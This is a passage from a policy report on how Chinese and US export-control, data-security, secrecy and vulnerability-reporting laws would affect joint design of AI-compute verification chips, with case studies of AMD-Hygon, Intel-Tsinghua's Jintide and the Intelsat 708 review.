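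The second is the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on export controls, gives the catalogue's history in *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025). China created it in 2001, when the country joined the World Trade Organization and free trade became the general rule, to cover ordinary technologies that the government still wanted to hold back. In 2020 the government added technologies related to national security. The catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law rather than the Export Control Law.

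Cryptographic chips were among those additions, and they are still there. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University, and CISTEC's *現行版《中国輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト》* (2026), which gives the catalogue as it stood on 12 June 2026, both include these restricted entries:

- 206401X covers the design of cryptographic chips, including fast algorithms and the "security design" of such chips. It probably covers the guarantee processor's logic and may cover an enclosure that protects its keys.
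- 206402X covers, among other things, inspecting the contents of network traffic at 500 gigabits a second or more. A network tap that analyses traffic between AI chips could reach that speed.
- 206403X includes trusted computing, the general term for hardware that proves which software a machine is running. A guarantee processor does something very similar.
- 206404X includes methods for discovering vulnerabilities and for capturing and analysing traffic.

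The catalogue also restricts several technologies for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second, including their overall design, networks and software. It does not specify the number format, so whether a single AI chip meets the threshold depends on how officials count. An H100 is below the threshold at 64 bits but about ten times above it at 16 bits. Any large cluster would be far above it. A Chinese engineer explaining how a guarantee processor connects to such a cluster would have to be careful about describing the cluster.

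A separate entry, 086301J, prohibits exporting information-security technology used by the Chinese government, financial sector, industry or research institutes if it involves state secrets. Exporters cannot get a licence for prohibited technology.

The entries in the Chinese catalogue are much less precise than an ECCN. They usually just name a field, and the catalogue has nothing like the EAR's "required" test. A company that designs an ordinary random number generator for a guarantee processor cannot tell from the words "security design technology" whether it needs a licence, so it would have to ask the authorities.

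#### How the licence works

For restricted technology, the company first applies to the provincial commerce department, which has 30 working days to review the application with the provincial science department. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent, and only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself and should receive a decision within 15 working days.

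The order of these steps suits the sale of a finished technology. In co-development, the engineers would have to describe the technology to the authorities before discussing it with the partners who would help invent it. The two reviews would also take about nine weeks together, and a substantial change to the design might mean starting them again.

Dual-use technology follows a different procedure. The ministries' July 2025 notice, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), puts it under the export-control rules. The company applies to the Ministry of Commerce for a dual-use licence, which again should take up to 45 working days. Cryptographic chip technology could fall under either procedure, so the company should ask the ministry which one applies.

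Chinese export restrictions also depend on who the American partner is. In December 2024 the Ministry of Commerce banned exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military purposes. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), a law-firm review, describes a similar measure against Japan from January 2026 as part of a trend towards controls aimed at particular countries. The National Security Agency belongs to the US Defense Department, so a Chinese company could not send it a prototype that counted as a dual-use item. The American rule on Chinese military end users is roughly equivalent, so companies in each country may not send the chip to the other government's experts who are best able to find a backdoor.

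### Explaining a design to a foreigner inside China

Article 2 of the Export Control Law covers transfers of controlled items from China to other countries, and also Chinese citizens and organisations providing such items to foreign organisations and individuals. The article sets no condition on where the second kind of transfer happens. If a Chinese engineer in Shanghai explains controlled encryption technology to an American visiting or living there, the text appears to cover the conversation.

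The 2024 regulations confirm that gifts, exhibitions and cooperation can count as exports, just as sales can. They contain nothing like the EAR's detailed rules on green cards, dual nationals or employees. A Chinese company therefore has no clear exception to rely on if an American engineer on its staff needs to see controlled files.

The rules behind the catalogue are narrower, defining a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Explaining a restricted but non-dual-use technology to an American who stays in China may fall outside that definition. That position would be much harder to defend if the American had come to a design review and was going to take the knowledge home.

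In June 2026 the ministry interpreted "transfer" broadly in a new system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals. According to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the system's examples of illegal technology transfer include joint research, employment, consultancy and exchanges. These examples apply only to minerals, but the ministry could easily take the same view of a chip project.

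Chinese companies that invest abroad must also follow the State Council's outbound-investment provisions, in force since 1 July 2026. According to Zhong Lun, these require a company to comply with the technology-export rules when it contributes technology in return for shares, licenses it or provides technical services. Collaborative development with foreign partners can also trigger the export-control rules, and sensitive technology can lead to a national security review. If an American and a Chinese company formed a joint venture in Singapore, the Chinese company would need to check these provisions and the American company would need to notify the Treasury.

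#### Does publishing the design help?

The Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations have no general exemption for published technology, but some individual controls do. The Ministry of Commerce's October 2025 notice restricting rare-earth technology exempted technology already in the public domain, basic scientific research and information needed for ordinary patent applications. The notice also made it an offence to publish controlled technology without permission. China suspended it the following month as part of its trade truce with the United States.

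If officials took the same approach to chips, American and Chinese engineers could freely discuss a published processor design, but a Chinese engineer might need a licence to publish a new one. In practice, Chinese researchers regularly publish work on cryptographic hardware, and the Institute of Computing Technology has released an entire processor design, XiangShan, as open source. Officials evidently tolerate a good deal of publication, but they might not tolerate it in a sensitive project with Americans.

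### Chip logs, floor plans and test reports

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, puts extra controls on "important data". The Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, define this as data that concerns particular fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision or scale, and that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused.

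A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data regulator, before sending such data abroad. Letting someone abroad view data stored in China also counts as sending it. BIS, by contrast, does not treat the ability to open a file as a release. The assessment result is valid for three years, so one application could cover regular reports from the same chips, as long as the purpose and kind of data did not change.

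Under Article 2 of the regulator's rules of 22 March 2024, a company has to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told it to or have published a category that covers the data. This leaves considerable room to share ordinary research. But the authorities can add categories, and design files can fall into them. GB/T 43697, a 2024 national standard on classifying data, links important data to technologies on the restricted list, and its examples include source code, chip layouts and test reports.

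These rules would probably apply as follows to three things a verification project needs:

- Chip logs. A signed certificate that one training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations probably isn't important data. A minute-by-minute record from every AI chip at a state-owned cloud company is far more sensitive, because it could reveal the country's computing capacity and who uses it.
- Data-centre layouts. A simple drawing of where the guarantee processor connects to a network card may be harmless. A full plan of the network and its security systems could help an attacker, so it is likely to be important data if the centre counts as critical infrastructure. For a military centre it would probably be a state secret.
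- Test results. A report that a mesh detected 98 out of 100 drilling attempts may need no approval. A report explaining how the other two attempts succeeded could be important data, restricted technology and information about an undisclosed vulnerability.

An export licence and a data assessment are separate requirements. Zhong Lun writes that a company making an outbound investment may have to satisfy both sets of rules for the same transfer.

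#### When the recipient is a foreign government

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. It applies even if the data are neither important nor secret. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases.

BIS has criminal investigators and checks what happens to American exports after they arrive. If it licensed an American company to send ten prototypes to a Chinese university, on condition that the university kept records and let BIS see them, the university would probably need Chinese approval before handing over those records. Article 32 of the Export Control Law also bars anyone from giving foreigners information about export controls if doing so could endanger national security. The new reporting system for minerals also covers people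 who improperly agree to on-site checks by foreign governments. The university would do best to get approval for the checks before accepting the American licence.

An inspection body set up under a treaty would be in a better position because it would not obviously be a judicial or law-enforcement body, though the article does not define those terms. The treaty could specify that the body is neither and name the Chinese ministry that approves each transfer.

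#### State secrets and espionage

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on 1 May 2024. Under Article 13, state secrets can concern defence, foreign affairs, the economy, science and technology, or national security. Unlike American classification rules, the law does not require the government to own or control the information. In principle, officials could therefore classify parts of a privately funded chip design that could not be classified in the United States.

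Article 36 of that law also covers data that become secret in combination. For example, operation counts from 20 data centres could together show how much computing power the military has, even though a single count might be harmless. An agreement could make this kind of disclosure much less likely by having each chip report only whether it is under the limit.

Chinese institutions can give foreigners state secrets only with official approval under the rules referred to in Article 37. This is as unhelpful to co-development as the American disclosure rules are. People who work with state secrets also need permission to travel abroad, so China's most experienced hardware-security engineers might be unable to attend a review in Geneva, even to discuss only published designs.

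The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, covers unclassified material as well as official secrets. Under Article 4, espionage can include obtaining or illegally providing documents, data or materials related to national security and interests. The law does not list which materials these are. Passing on a file with proper approval should not count as providing it illegally, so there is good reason to get approval in writing.

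Article 4 also covers people who accept tasks from a foreign espionage organisation. If the National Security Agency set the questions for a joint attack test, a Chinese tester who knowingly answered them would take a serious personal risk. Section 744.6 of the EAR creates a comparable problem for Americans who help Chinese military intelligence.

### A flaw found by the joint test team

China's rules on security vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued them jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security. They cover suppliers of hardware and software in China, network operators, and people who look for or publish vulnerabilities.

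Article 7 requires a supplier that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The report must describe the product, the affected versions, and the vulnerability's technical characteristics, danger and scope. The ministry's platform passes the information to the national computer emergency centre and a centre connected to the police. Article 9 restricts what people who find vulnerabilities may publish. Its seventh item forbids giving unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

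A joint test team would want very different rules. It would probably agree that both halves of the team learn of a flaw together, and that nobody else hears about it until the designers have repaired it. Now suppose that a tester in Shenzhen extracts the signing key from a prototype on a Monday. What the tester may do depends on who supplies the chip:

| Supplier of the chip | Report to the Chinese government | Telling American testers |
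|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company | Due by Wednesday, once the company knows | Forbidden on the ordinary reading until the flaw is public |
| An American company with no business in China | Article 7 probably does not apply | Allowed for the supplier, but not for an independent American laboratory |
| A joint company in China | Due by Wednesday | Unclear for engineers employed by the American shareholder |

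In the first case, the Chinese government would learn within two days how to forge certificates, while the American half of the test team would know nothing. American officials would be very unlikely to accept this in a system meant to detect Chinese cheating. American agencies might also keep a flaw secret, but the Chinese rule would require disclosure every time, while no comparable American rule requires a company to report every flaw in an ordinary product to the US government.

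A confidentiality clause would not solve this, because the Chinese company would still have to report. At best, the contract could entitle the American government to the same information at the same time, but under the ordinary reading of Article 9 the Chinese company could not lawfully send it.

Two arguments support a narrower reading. First, Article 7 concerns suppliers, and a prototype with no users may not yet count as a supplied product. Second, Article 9 opens by referring to people who publish vulnerabilities through websites, the media, conferences or competitions, so a private report between colleagues may fall outside it. The second argument is weaker because the seventh item of Article 9 uses "provide" rather than "publish". A Chinese company would be unwise to rely on either argument without written confirmation from the industry ministry.

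Even with that confirmation, the testers might need a technology licence to teach the American side how they found a flaw, rather than just report that a particular version fails. Teaching the method could be an export of "vulnerability discovery" technology under 206404X.

### How the rules work in practice

The best-known case under the vulnerability rules involves Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a very serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The rules allow engineers to tell the supplier, so the ministry's complaint was that the company had not promptly told the government. The penalty was mild, but it would make other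 companies reluctant to delay a report.

Officials have used the technology catalogue in political disputes. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say over the sale of TikTok's algorithm. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers founded and moved to Singapore. It cited the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. Both cases suggest that moving work outside China would not remove it from the ministry's authority, though neither shows how the ministry treats a research project on cryptographic chips.

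The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that, by March 2025, it had assessed 44 applications to export important data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 categories of data, of which the regulator allowed 325, or 64 per cent. Companies therefore have a realistic chance of approval for ordinary business data, but data about computing capacity would probably get a stricter review.

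In 2023 China's state security authorities raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid conversations between foreign clients and Chinese experts. State television accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. A design review differs from paid consulting, but it also consists largely of foreigners asking Chinese specialists detailed questions.

Chinese engineers who break export-control or technology-export rules now also risk being barred from leaving the country. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) explains that, since 15 September 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and other authorities may impose these exit bans on Chinese citizens whose violations may endanger industrial or technological security. A commentary in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a trade centre run by the Shenzhen government, notes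 that the rule sets no maximum length for the bans. The authorities need to show only that harm is possible. The commentary advises companies to obtain technology licences before sending engineers abroad for research, training or technical services. The rule is so new that there is no useful record of how officials apply it.

China can blacklist American participants. On 5 August 2026 the Ministry of Commerce banned Chinese organisations and individuals from cooperating with Compliance Testing, an Arizona test laboratory, because it had helped the US telecommunications regulator take measures against Chinese companies. The Shenzhen bulletin also reports that China stopped its product-certification bodies from hiring American certification bodies for follow-up factory inspections. A project planning to use independent American laboratories or factory observers would have to check that China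 still allowed them to take part.

### The seven packages under Chinese law

The table shows what a civilian Chinese company or university would probably need before sharing unpublished work with an American civilian partner. Sharing any package that contains state secrets also requires approval under the State Secrets Law.

| Package | Main Chinese rules | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Usually none for requirements and interfaces; State Secrets Law for attack lists based on secret work | Usually nobody outside the institution; otherwise the competent secrecy authorities |
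| Secure-processor logic design | Cryptography Law and 2023 regulations; catalogue entries 206401X and 206403X | Ministry of Commerce with the State Cryptography Administration for dual-use cryptography; provincial commerce and science departments for other restricted technology |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Possibly 206401X, if the enclosure is part of a cryptographic chip's security design | As for the logic design |
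| Integration into an AI chip | Supercomputer entries; 206402X for fast traffic inspection; Data Security Law for details of data centres | Commerce and science departments; Cyberspace Administration for important data |
| Fabrication | Dual-use regulations for listed items and technology; Data Security Law for sensitive production data | Ministry of Commerce; Cyberspace Administration |
| Attack testing | 2021 vulnerability rules; 206404X; qualification rules for laboratories that certify cryptography | Industry ministry receives flaw reports, but the rules provide no procedure for approving disclosure to foreign testers; commerce and science departments license methods; State Cryptography Administration qualifies laboratories |
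| Key provisioning | Usually none for public keys; cryptography export rules for key-management equipment and technology | Ministry of Commerce with the State Cryptography Administration |

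## What happened when US and Chinese firms built security chips together?

Companies from the two countries have already tested several of these rules. The American chipmaker AMD licensed a processor design to a Chinese partner in 2016, apparently without needing an export licence. AMD had to stop helping three years later, when BIS put the partner on the Entity List. Intel's arrangement with Tsinghua University and the Chinese chip company Montage also began in 2016 and still produces new processors. Intel supplies finished chips and the Chinese side designs the hardware that checks them, so the partners need to explain much less to each other. In an older case, American engineers commented on a Chinese investigation of a rocket crash during a 1996 satellite launch. Their employers later paid tens of millions of dollars to settle charges that this was unlicensed assistance.

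### AMD and Hygon

AMD needed money, and its partner wanted a Chinese processor that could run software written for x86, the instruction set that most servers use. The partner was Hygon, which American documents call Higon or THATIC. In February 2016 they formed two joint companies, and Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, describe who owned them and what each did:

- Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) belonged 51 per cent to AMD and 49 per cent to Hygon. It held the licence to AMD's design and ordered the silicon from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries.
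- Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design belonged 70 per cent to Hygon and 30 per cent to AMD. It asked for changes to suit the Chinese market, then packaged and sold the finished processors.

AMD reported in its 2019 accounts that the licence was worth $293 million, payable as the work reached agreed milestones, plus royalties on sales. It contributed patents to the joint companies but had no obligation to fund them.

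The licence covered a single processor core, the first generation of AMD's Zen design, with suggested layouts for the rest of the chip. According to Cutress and Wilson, HMC gave the Chengdu company floorplans, which show where each block sits on the chip, but not the code that describes the circuits. The Chengdu company proposed changes, and AMD engineers working at HMC approved or rejected them. Withholding that code protects a commercial secret, but it would not work for a verification chip, because a reviewer who sees only a floorplan cannot tell whether the logic contains a backdoor.

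#### Replacing the cryptography

According to O'Keeffe and Spegele's (2019) Wall Street Journal investigation, *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'*, AMD did not have to apply for an export licence because it removed the parts of the chip that would have needed one, including the encryption. Chinese algorithms replaced these parts.

The clearest example is a feature of AMD's server processors that encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. It is meant to keep the server's operator from reading a customer's data. AMD's version uses Western standards such as RSA, SHA and AES. Cutress and Wilson found from changes to the Linux operating system that Hygon's version uses the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 instead.

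A verification project could divide the work the same way. American engineers would leave out the encryption circuits to avoid US encryption controls, and Chinese engineers would add their own. But the American government would want to inspect the Chinese circuits, and the Chinese engineers might need a licence from their own government to explain them.

Cutress and Wilson also tested two of the finished systems and found unannounced changes. Several common arithmetic instructions ran at half the speed they do on AMD's own server chips. Cutress and Wilson suspect that AMD had to slow the design before exporting it. The controls on processor-core technology in ECCN 3E002 could be the reason. AMD would not discuss the differences.

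The random number generator was harder to interpret. On Hygon's server chip, the instruction that supplies fresh randomness took 27,100 clock cycles to produce a 64-bit number, compared with 2,365 on AMD's desktop version. A related instruction ran faster than AMD's. Cutress and Wilson conclude that Hygon's random numbers are of lower quality, but timings alone cannot establish this. As they acknowledge, the slow instruction might be collecting randomness from more sources, which would be an improvement, and some of AMD's other processors are just as slow. If a guarantee processor's random numbers were predictable, someone else could guess a signing key it created. Its reviewers would need to see the generator's design and raw output, since two experienced testers with working chips could not settle the question without them.

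#### Had the US government agreed?

In a June 2019 statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD's general counsel wrote that the company had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies from 2015 onwards. He said that none had objected, and that before AMD transferred anything, the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted.

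O'Keeffe and Spegele, who interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials as well as industry executives and lawyers, give a more critical account. Pentagon officials repeatedly asked AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. AMD replied that the committee had no authority over this kind of joint venture, and the Treasury, which leads the committee, eventually agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department wrote to AMD that it suspected an export-control violation, and AMD answered that it was following the rules. Some officials believed that AMD had split the venture in two to get around the regulators. Robert Spalding, a former National Security Council official, accused AMD of "using the letter of the law to violate the spirit of the law".

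AMD said it had chosen the structure for business and technical reasons and to comply with the rules. It accused the Journal of making factual errors and leaving out the company's protections against reverse engineering. The Journal stood by its story, Fortune (2019) reported.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Commerce Department could have told AMD that the technology it described needed no licence, and later suspected that the engineers had gone beyond that description. No public penalty against AMD appears to have followed. But the Defense Department's silence in 2015 evidently did not bind it, and one agency's view that a transfer was lawful did not stop another from trying to undo it.

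#### The Entity List and afterwards

The collaboration ended because of who owned AMD's partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) listed Hygon, both joint companies and Sugon, a supercomputer maker that held shares in Hygon. BIS noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. In the rule, BIS did not accuse AMD of breaking the law or name any controlled technology in the processors. The listing took effect on 24 June 2019, with a presumption that BIS would deny any licence.

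BIS called Sugon the majority owner of Hygon. Hygon said in its Shanghai listing announcement of August 2022 that Sugon held 36.44 per cent in June 2019 and that no shareholder controlled the company. A stake of that size would not alone have triggered the ownership rule that BIS later wrote and then suspended. The size of the stake made no difference in 2019, because BIS named each company individually.

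AMD stopped providing technical support, but Hygon kept the licence. In the 2022 announcement, Hygon said that nobody had restricted its use of AMD's technology and that its own engineers had developed the later generations. AMD kept the right to use intellectual property that Hygon derived from the licensed design, but Hygon thought AMD was unlikely to use it because the two companies' designs had diverged. In its report for 2020, AMD still expected royalties.

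The listing ended the cooperation, but Hygon kept selling processors, although Cutress and Wilson wrote in early 2020 that the listing had in effect killed the project. Hygon's sales rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 2.31 billion in 2021, even though it could not renew its contracts with some suppliers of chip-design software. The dividend figures in its latest annual report, 海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026), imply a profit of about 2.5 billion yuan for 2025. This success is hard to explain if the Chinese partner saw only floorplans. Hygon's engineers may have learned more through HMC than the published account of the workflow suggests, or worked out a great deal for themselves.

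AMD had not planned to share more technology anyway. A few weeks before the listing, its chief executive, Lisa Su, called the deal a "single-generation technology license" and said no further transfers were under discussion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*. The listing therefore cut off support for an existing design but probably did not prevent a second one.

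It also led to a loss of control over some prototypes. An American subsidiary that had been testing the processors closed, and someone sold its engineering systems, which is how Cutress and Wilson got two of them. Such a loss would be more serious for a verification chip, especially if the prototypes contained working keys or flaws the designers had not yet fixed.

### Intel, Tsinghua and Montage

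The Jintide processor comes closer to a verification chip, because Chinese hardware monitors an American processor from outside. Under the January 2016 agreement, Intel supplied its standard Xeon server processors, Tsinghua University developed a checking module and its software, and Montage sold the combined product. Intel also agreed to fund the work for three years, which Tsinghua called one of the company's largest investments in any university.

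The designers presented the result at an engineering conference in 2019. They started from the premise that nobody who buys a modern processor knows everything in it (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). A processor has so many transistors that a small malicious circuit would be very hard to find by inspection, so the Tsinghua team tried to check how the processor behaves.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Jintide*, show a 24-core Xeon sharing its package with two added chips. One records the data that passes between the processor and other devices. The other is a reconfigurable processor, whose circuits can be rearranged for different tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor* (2019) adds that Tsinghua replaced some of the components through which the Xeon reaches its memory, so that it could record that traffic too. The system works roughly as follows:

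1. The tracing chips record what enters and leaves the Xeon during a short period.
2. The reconfigurable processor works out what the Xeon should have done with those inputs, following the published description of the x86 instructions.
3. If the recorded outputs differ from the expected ones, the system reports a problem.

Suppose a program has the Xeon add two numbers and store the result. If the Xeon also copies a password to the network card, the recording contains traffic that the program would not produce. The check would probably miss a backdoor that never produces a wrong output, such as one that leaks information through tiny differences in timing.

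It can also miss a backdoor that is active at the wrong moment. If the system checks a random 1 per cent of the Xeon's operation and always recognises misbehaviour when it sees it, it has a 1 per cent chance of catching a backdoor that acts once. For a backdoor that acts on 300 separate occasions, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. (The 1 per cent is an illustration, not a figure for Jintide.)

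#### What each side could see

The Chinese engineers needed to know how to place extra chips beside the Xeon and connect them to its memory and other devices, so Intel presumably gave them some unpublished information about the package. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Intel shared the design files for its processor cores, or that its engineers could read all the logic of Tsinghua's module. Each side could work largely without knowing the internal design of the other's part, much as Petrie and Aarne propose when they put the guarantee processor on the network card.

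Public accounts also don't mention any special US permission. Intel was supplying a product it already sold commercially, so it probably relied on the ordinary export rules for server processors. Relying on those rules could become harder, because BIS's thresholds for advanced chips apply to any processor that reaches them, and Intel keeps adding circuits for AI calculations to its Xeons.

The choice of partners also helped. BIS does not appear to have put either Tsinghua or Montage on the Entity List. A co-author of the 2019 presentation worked for the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which BIS listed in 2020, but Jintide did not depend on Qihoo 360 the way AMD's venture depended on Hygon.

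Montage has continued to release new versions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip designer repacks Intel 5th Gen Xeon Emerald Rapids CPUs* describes a fifth generation with up to 48 cores, Chinese encryption and built-in chips that monitor the hardware. The newest version found in a web search is the Jintide C6P, which is based on Intel's Granite Rapids processors. It has up to 86 cores and additional security and tracking features, according to 3DTested's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security*.

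Jintide shows that a company can sell a processor with a foreign monitor attached for several product generations. Its monitor protects the server's owner against a dishonest manufacturer, so the owner has every reason to keep it working. A guarantee processor would be harder to secure, because it must protect a foreign government against a dishonest owner, who might open the package or feed the tracing chips false signals. It would need the tamper-resistant enclosure and carefully guarded keys, and Jintide offers no precedent for US and Chinese firms designing those together.

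### Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed into a hillside seconds after take-off, destroying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had built. China reported six deaths, though some foreign observers suspected many more. Insurers would not cover later launches until outside experts had reviewed the Chinese investigation. Loral organised a review committee that included engineers from European companies and from Hughes, another American satellite maker.

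The Chinese investigators had traced the crash to a broken connection in the rocket's guidance unit. The committee met them in California and Beijing, doubted this explained all the flight data, and suggested they look at another part of the unit. Chinese engineers later found the fault there. The committee's secretary sent a draft report to China in May 1996, before the State Department had approved anything.

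Loral had permission to export the satellite for launch, but no licence to help with a failure investigation. The State Department treated the review as an unlicensed defence service under the ITAR. A House select committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the advice could make Chinese rockets, and possibly missiles, more reliable. Loral maintained that its engineers had only reviewed Chinese conclusions, but accepted that it had broken its own policy by sending the report without consulting the State Department.

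In 2002 Loral settled the case for $20 million, including $6 million to improve its compliance with export rules. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Their settlement also covered help after an earlier launch failure, in 1995. A Commerce Department official had cleared information that Hughes gave the Chinese about that failure, but Cox's committee concluded that he lacked the authority because the State Department controlled that information.

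Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1999, which moved commercial satellites from Commerce Department control to the State Department's munitions list. The act also required a separate licence for any help with a launch-failure investigation, even if the launch was already licensed. American-built satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. Many commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, after Congress allowed the change, but Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China.

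Attack-testing a verification chip would involve similar conversations. Suppose Chinese testers blame a failed prototype on a faulty voltage sensor, and an American colleague says that, judging by their data, the problem is in the start-up code instead. She has helped them find a fault without handing over any drawings. Her remark should not count as a defence service if the chip contains only civilian technology, but it could if the sensor came from a military project.

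The crash also showed how hard it is to keep track of security hardware abroad. Searchers recovered much of the satellite's wreckage, but not the circuit boards that decrypted commands from the ground, which the explosion had probably destroyed. Verification chips would spend years in buildings that the other side controls, so their designers have to assume that some devices will go missing.

### Comparing the three cases

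| Case | What the American side shared | Permission it relied on | What ended or preserved the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Hygon | A licence to one processor core, floorplans, and AMD engineers' decisions on proposed changes | By AMD's account, a Commerce Department notice that the technology was unrestricted | The Entity List ended AMD's support; Hygon kept the licence and continued alone |
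| Intel, Tsinghua and Montage | Finished processors, money and probably some packaging and connection details | Probably the ordinary rules for commercial server processors | Little need for design files, and main partners that stayed off the Entity List |
| Intelsat 708 | Engineers' comments on the cause of a failure | A licence for the launch, which did not cover the review | The government pursued the companies, and Congress tightened the law |

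AMD shared more than Intel and also chose a partner with military connections, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference ended AMD's venture. BIS's stated reasons for the listing concern the partner. If Intel had worked with Sugon instead of Tsinghua, its more limited arrangement would probably have ended too, because an Entity Listing also restricts ordinary processors.

### What might differ with both governments behind the project?

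The US government did not want the joint product for its own use in any of these cases. At best it tolerated a commercial deal. If it needed a verification chip to check China's compliance with an agreement, US officials would have a reason to approve transfers they would refuse to a company seeking revenue. They could also agree with Chinese officials in advance on who would participate from China, which neither AMD nor Intel could do.

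Individual agencies might still oppose a project that had government backing. The committee that decides on Entity Listings includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. A single department could therefore keep a Chinese partner on the list even if the others wanted it in the project. In AMD's case, the Treasury and Defense departments disagreed for years about whether anyone could review the deal.

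The US and Chinese governments had an agreement on protecting American satellite technology at Chinese launch sites, but it did not authorise American engineers to help explain a crash. A government-backed chip project could have the same problem if its permissions covered design and testing but not work after a prototype fails.

The commercial record is also a poor guide to how often such cooperation succeeds. Deals become widely known when they produce a product or a scandal, while companies rarely publicise licensed exchanges that went smoothly or ideas their lawyers rejected. None of the three cases required both American and Chinese security agencies to inspect and rely on the same design.

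A government project would also be less likely to survive an interruption. When AMD withdrew, Hygon could develop its processors alone because its customers did not need AMD's approval. If American engineers had to leave a verification project halfway through and the Chinese team finished the chip, the US government would have reviewed only part of the design and would have little reason to trust the certificates the chip signed.

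## How much can be done in the open, as published research or standards work?

A team that worked in public could write the specification and most of the processor's logic without a US licence, even if Huawei engineers took part. The EAR do not cover published technology, the results of open research, or much of what engineers tell one another while writing a public standard. Publishing would also limit the damage if one partner left halfway, because both sides would still have the files. But the engineers would want to keep production files, AI-chip interfaces and newly found flaws private, and these usually stay under the EAR. Physical prototypes do too, because the exclusions cover only information and software.

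### What counts as published

Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restricting their further distribution (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, text as of August 2026). Posting files on an open website, placing them in a public library, or distributing them at a conference that any interested person can attend is enough. A website that admits only people who sign a confidentiality agreement does not qualify.

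Publishing unclassified technology takes it out of export controls whatever its ECCN, apart from special rules for encryption software and for files that make firearms. This includes 3E001 technology that would otherwise need a licence for China. If Nvidia posted a description of how its AI chips read memory, American engineers could discuss that description with Chinese ones, but Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to post it. If the design files for a security block are published, nobody needs to argue about whether they count as AI-chip technology.

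The rules on supercomputers, military end users and the Entity List also don't apply to a published file, because they cover only items subject to the EAR, which a published file is not. The exception is Section 744.6, under which an American would still need a licence to help Chinese military intelligence understand a published design.

Engineers also share technology in conversation. Suppose an American explains on a call why the team rejected a simpler random number generator. If the public design notes give the same reason, she is repeating published information, but if she has just worked it out and told nobody else, she is releasing unpublished technology. If that technology is for a signing-only processor, she would still need no licence to share it with an ordinary Chinese university, but she would need one to share it with Huawei.

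The team can avoid this by reviewing the design in public. Anyone interested could join the call, and the engineers could post their notes and answer later questions on an open website. The engineers would have to sincerely intend to make the material public. If they posted a file for an hour at an address that only Huawei knew, BIS could reasonably call that a disguised export.

Section 734.7 also lets an American send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers if she intends it to become public once a journal accepts it. This would cover a draft paper on tamper sensors by American and Chinese authors, but not a manufacturing manual that its owner never meant to publish, even if it were labeled a manuscript.

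### Research that the team intends to publish

Research results can fall outside the EAR before anyone has written them up. BIS's *Part 734*, as it stood in April 2026, excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion doesn't depend on whether a journal accepts the paper.

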